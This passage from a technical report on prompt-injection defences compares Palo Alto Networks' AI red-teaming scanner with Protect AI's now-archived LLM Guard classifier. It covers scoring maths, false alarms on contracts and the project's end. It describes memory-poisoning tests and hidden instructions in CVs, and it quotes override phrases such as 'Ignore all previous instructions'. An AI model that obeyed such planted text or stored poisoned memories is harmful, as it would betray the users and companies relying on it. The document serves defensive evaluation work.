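The effects of some attacks can outlast the scan. A memory poisoning test checks whether an agent can be made to store false information that influences later conversations. If the test succeeds, the customer has to clean the agent's memory, so it is safer to scan a copy of the agent than the live one.

### Additions in 2026

In January 2026 Palo Alto Networks began adding suggested security settings to scan reports. The company's *AI Red Teaming* explains that if prompt injections succeed, for example, the report recommends turning on protection against them in the platform's runtime filter. The customer still has to create and apply the settings. The suggestions save work for customers who already use the filter and give others a reason to buy it. The same update added tests for responses that could damage a company's reputation, such as a chatbot endorsing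 a competitor or a political candidate.

Scans in more languages followed in April. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) explains that a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply in German or French. The product now supports 13 languages, counting traditional and simplified Chinese separately. Since April, every request from the scanner has also carried an identifying label, so that security staff don't mistake a test for a real attack. Developers have to make sure their systems don't treat labelled requests differently, or the scan won't test what users get.

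The scanner can now also attack through images, audio, and PDF or Markdown files if the target accepts them. Its category for indirect prompt injection works only if the target accepts uploaded files. The recruiter in the earlier example could use it to check whether a hidden line in a CV would change the applicant's score.

According to Palo Alto Networks (2026), customers have been able since July to choose which categories of goals the agent pursues. In August the company began letting them correct the judge models' verdicts and recalculate the score. Even a small error rate in those verdicts can inflate the reported success rate. If 10% of attacks really succeed and the judge detects all of them, but also mistakes 5% of the failures for successes, the reported rate will be 14.5%.

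According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the system keeps the original verdict when someone corrects it, and downloaded reports show who made the change and when. This helps a buyer who receives a scan report from a chatbot's developer, because the developer benefits from a low score.

Corrections will probably lower scores more often than they raise them. The main table of attack details for a library scan lists only prompts with at least one reply that the judge marked as compromised. A reviewer can easily spot a false alarm there, but has to download the full data to look for attacks the judge missed entirely. The judge also uses corrections as feedback in later scans of the same target, so a lower score next time may reflect a change in the judge rather than an improvement in the application.

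### How repeated attempts count

Because a model's answers vary, AI Red Teaming runs each library prompt several times and counts the attack as one success if any attempt succeeds.

Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works can make the reported success rate much higher than the chance that a single attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the attack counts as successful 48.8% of the time. With five attempts, the figure would be 67.2%. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming* confirms that the scanner repeats prompts but doesn't specify how many times.

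The effect of repeating prompts depends on how consistent the target is. If 20% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the reported rate stays at 20% however often they are repeated. Counting any success makes sense for security, since an attacker can also try again. But the resulting rate is the share of attacks that worked at least once, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often a single malicious message will get through. Current rates also may not be comparable with Scout's 56.7%, because Protect AI did not say how many times Recon tried each prompt or how it counted repeated successes.

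Errors also affect the success rate, because the calculation leaves out requests that produce them. Suppose a scanner sends 100 attacks, an application's filter rejects 40 with an error message, and 15 of the other 60 succeed. If the scanner treats the rejections as errors, it will report a success rate of 25%, although only 15 of the 100 attacks worked.

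## Outside tests and the end of LLM Guard, 2025 to 2026

When Protect AI released version 2 of its prompt injection classifier in April 2024, it published test results. It measured an accuracy of 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. In this test, the classifier caught 99.74% of the attacks (its recall), and 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were attacks (its precision).

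### One real alarm in ten

Protect AI did not publish a false positive rate, but it can be calculated from the other three figures. They imply that the test contained about 10,090 attacks and 9,910 harmless prompts, and that the classifier flagged about 920 of the harmless ones, or 9.3%. The same calculation gives 10.0% for version 1, which Protect AI ran on the same prompts.

Half of the test prompts were attacks, but the share is far lower in most real applications. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts and 100 of them are attacks.

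| | Protect AI's test | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,090 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 10,060 | almost 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,910 | 9,900 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 920 | 920 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 91.6% | 9.8% |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns, but the second column has 99 harmless prompts for every attack, so roughly one in ten flagged prompts is an attack. If the chatbot blocks every flagged prompt, it turns away 920 harmless prompts to stop 100 attacks.

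Protect AI also tested the classifier on data closer to its training material. Precision and recall were both above 99.9%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The higher rate of 9.3% on new datasets suggested that the classifier might have trouble with other unfamiliar kinds of text.

### False alarms on contracts

When a company uses an LLM to review contracts, the LLM reads text written by the other side, who might have added instructions for it. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work at the contract review company Ivo AI, tested whether eleven freely available detectors, including both versions of Protect AI's, could catch such instructions. They used 683 commercial contracts from a live review system and 510 public contracts that companies had filed with the US financial regulator.

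They split each contract into pieces of up to 512 tokens, the most that Protect AI's classifier can process at once, and counted the contract as flagged if any piece scored above 0.5. To measure detection, they inserted nine instructions into 60 contracts from each set. The last column below shows how many of these insertions a detector caught in the public contracts while flagging at most 1% of clean ones.

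| Detector | Clean commercial contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Inserted instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 2.0% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 3.3% |
| Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 23.9% |
| Five fixed text patterns | 0.29% | 0% | 22.2% |

Version 1 rarely flagged anything, including attacks, which makes it look much better than version 2 here. Five simple search patterns for phrases such as "disregard all previous" caught far more attacks than either version. In Protect AI's own test, the two versions had similar false positive rates, 9.3% and 10.0%.

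Part of the problem is that errors add up over a long document. If a detector wrongly flags 4.5% of pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag 60% of 20-piece contracts, because the chance of clearing all 20 pieces is 0.955^20, or 40%. The median contract in both sets had 13 pieces. By the same calculation, at the 9.3% rate from Protect AI's test, version 2 would flag 72% of contracts that long, so a result of 60.61% is not very surprising.

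This check is rough because pieces of the same contract resemble each other, so their errors are not independent. Length also doesn't fully explain the results, since the public contracts had more pieces on average, yet version 2 flagged fewer of them.

Legal language probably contributed. Heimann and colleagues scored 504 single-sentence instructions with different openings. Version 2 gave them an average score of 0.536 without an opening. Adding either "Ignore all previous instructions" or the routine legal phrase "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised the average to almost 1, the maximum. None of the other detectors reacted as strongly to the legal phrase.

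The surrounding text also caused both versions to miss real attacks. Version 1 detected three of the four bluntest instructions on their own, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. Version 2 detected all four on their own, but adding one to a contract it had not already flagged triggered a flag only 9% of the time, the same rate as for harmless additions. The 9% figure comes from only 11 contracts, because version 2 had already flagged the other 49.

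Heimann and colleagues ran the classifier directly, not through LLM Guard, whose default threshold is 0.92. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the last column of the table suggests that version 2 would still not be useful for contracts. With the threshold high enough to keep false positives to 1%, the classifier caught only 2% of the inserted instructions. Version 2 was noticeably better at telling an altered contract from its original when the instructions concerned confidentiality instead of service levels.

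### Short prompts and AI agents

The classifier is better suited to short prompts, but its results there varied widely too. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) ran LLM Guard's PromptInjection scanner with version 2 on four sets of prompts. The scanner did badly on the two sets that consist largely of harmful requests and jailbreaks, but this is a weak criticism because Protect AI had deliberately left jailbreaks to another detector.

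The other two sets test prompt injection itself. On the larger one, which has 3,986 conventional examples, the scanner had a macro-F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the best of the researchers' own models. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to attacks and harmless prompts. With false positives limited to 5%, the scanner caught 33% of the attacks, more than any of the researchers' models but far below the 99.74% in Protect AI's test.

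The smaller set pairs 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system", as a question about making a spreadsheet ignore blank cells would. The scanner's macro-F1 on this set was 0.45, slightly worse than random guessing, and at the 5% limit it caught one of the 339 attacks. A basic word-counting model that Akinrele and Gowda trained on only 694 prompts reached a macro-F1 of 0.81.

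The classifier can also miss attacks. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* reports that the unmodified version 2 raised no false alarms on a public test of 116 prompts but caught only 36.7% of the attacks. After astoreyai trained it further on examples from the same collection, it caught 81.7%, with a precision of 98%. A team with labelled examples of its own traffic might get a similar improvement, although gains on one collection may not carry over to another.

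In 2025 Meta compared several detectors in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where AI agents carry out tasks and come across injected instructions. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a repost of Meta's text, Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. Meta's own 86M model prevented 81.2%. Meta did not name the version of Protect AI's classifier, and it had an interest in the result. Its model also did much worse on contracts, where it caught little more than the five text patterns did.

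None of these figures accounts for attackers who adapt to a particular detector. Akinrele and Gowda review research suggesting that many detectors fail against such attackers.

### The case for a cheap first check

Given its limits, the free classifier is best suited to being a cheap first check on short English prompts, so contracts are a harsh test for it. Protect AI's *LLM Security without compromising cost, speed, and accuracy* advertised low costs on ordinary processors, but it also made a broader claim, calling LLM Guard "the market's most precise LLM security solution".

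A first check can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the chatbot example, the application could send the roughly 1,020 flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate detector, which would then have 90% fewer prompts to check. But attacks that the first detector misses would go straight to the model. That would be few attacks at the recall from Protect AI's test, and 63 of the 100 at the 36.7% recall that astoreyai measured.

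For contracts, Heimann and colleagues used general-purpose LLMs for both steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, read everything, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever Haiku flagged. In the commercial set, this combination caught 90% of the inserted instructions and flagged no clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. The researchers did not measure speed, and a small classifier is probably still faster. A chatbot that must answer immediately may need that speed, but a contract review can usually wait a few seconds.

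### Layer, the paid alternative

Protect AI kept its better detectors for paying customers. It had planned a paid version of LLM Guard called Laiyer AI, according to VentureBeat's *Protect AI expands efforts to secure LLMs with open source acquisition*, but the product it eventually sold was Layer. Protect AI promised Layer's commercial partners models for longer texts, higher accuracy and better handling of unusual cases.

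Layer also worked differently from LLM Guard, which checks only the texts that a developer's code passes to it. Layer used eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside an operating system's core. According to Protect AI, this let Layer record an application's database queries and calls to other programs as well as its prompts and replies. For example, if a hidden line in a CV made a recruiter's assistant look up employees' salaries, Layer could record the database query. A security team could also use Layer to monitor applications whose developers had never added a filter.

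Requests did not have to wait for this monitoring, so an alert could come too late to stop an attack. Layer could apparently also block some attacks, since SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as filtering malicious prompts. CyberSecTools' *Protect AI Layer* lists 27 ready-made policies based on 15 scanners. LLM Guard also has 15 input scanners, but it is unclear whether they are the same ones.

In the same explanation of Layer, Protect AI wrote that filters like LLM Guard, its own free tool, were effective in trials but quickly became "unsustainable at scale" because of the computing cost of scanning every message. It said this cost grew exponentially, although scanning twice as many messages should cost roughly twice as much. The cost is still real for a large company, and the argument shows that Protect AI no longer saw LLM Guard as the tool for its biggest customers.

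### The last release and the archive

Protect AI released the last version of LLM Guard, 0.3.16, in May 2025, shortly after Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy the company. Some work on the code continued, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change as late as 13 October 2025.

Ben dates the archiving of the repository to 9 July 2026. His employer, Grepture, sells a replacement for LLM Guard, and he is the only source for the exact day, but the archiving itself is not in doubt. Suphi Cankurt (2026) reports in *LLM Guard*, a page on the website AppSec Santa, that Protect AI has said it no longer develops or maintains the project or its Hugging Face models. Heimann and colleagues also noted that version 2's repository was archived. Ben attributes the decision to changed priorities after the acquisition, which is plausible, but Protect AI's statement, as Cankurt relays it, gives no reason.

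LLM Guard kept gaining stars on GitHub after its last release. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. LLM Guard had 1,665 stars on 13 May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 2,164 that October. Cankurt put the number at 3,200 by October 2026, almost twice as many as when releases stopped. The increase shows that many developers discovered LLM Guard after it stopped getting new versions, but stars don't measure how many people use the software, and few users withdraw them when a project ends.

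Some users, such as Flowable and LangChain, are easier to identify. Protect AI also said that unnamed start-ups selling LLM security used the classifier. In 2026 HikmaAI published a compressed copy of version 2, about half the original size. HikmaAI states in *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) that it did no retraining, so anyone who uses this copy is using a detector from 2024.

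### Running an unmaintained detector

LLM Guard still works after July 2026, and its classifier gives the same text the same score as before. But attackers find new wording, and nobody at Protect AI will retrain the classifier to recognise it. Ben points out that the Secrets scanner has a similar problem, because it can't recognise access keys in formats that providers introduce later.

When someone finds a security flaw in a library that LLM Guard depends on, users have to fix it themselves. They may also have to keep using old versions of other software. The last release, for example, doesn't support Python 3.13.

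A community fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, deals with some of this. Its PyPI page, *LLM Guard Rails*, lists fixes for two vulnerabilities in libraries LLM Guard depends on and for old bugs in the Anonymize, PromptInjection and MaliciousURLs scanners. The fork also supports Python 3.13 and 3.14, lets developers change a scanner's threshold without reloading its model, and adds a scanner with more than ten patterns for detecting attacks on AI agents.

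The fork's list of improvements does not include a retrained injection classifier, so switching to the fork makes LLM Guard safer to install but probably no better at telling a contract clause from an attack. A team could retrain the classifier, as astoreyai did, or replace only that scanner and keep others such as BanSubstrings and JSON, which follow fixed rules and don't need updating as attacks change. Ben recommends first listing the scanners an application uses, because most teams run only a few.

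### The runtime filter in Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks sells its own filter as part of Prisma AIRS, but it is unclear whether any part of LLM Guard or Layer went into it. In *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation*, Swanson (2025) credited Protect AI's huntr programme with contributing to the platform's model scanning, but he did not mention LLM Guard or Layer when describing runtime protection.

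The timing suggests that the filter did not begin with Protect AI's technology. A feature list that Constellation Research published before the purchase closed already included protection against prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks listed runtime protection among the combined companies' offerings without attributing it to either company.

Prisma AIRS may have incorporated parts of Layer later. The filter in its version 2.0 inspects exchanges between agents and their tools, and Layer also tracked tool calls. But any product that protects agents needs to do this, so the similarity is weak evidence. A company that moves from LLM Guard to Prisma AIRS can't assume that the new filter has or lacks the old classifier's weaknesses, and should test it on the company's own harmless messages and documents before letting it block anything.
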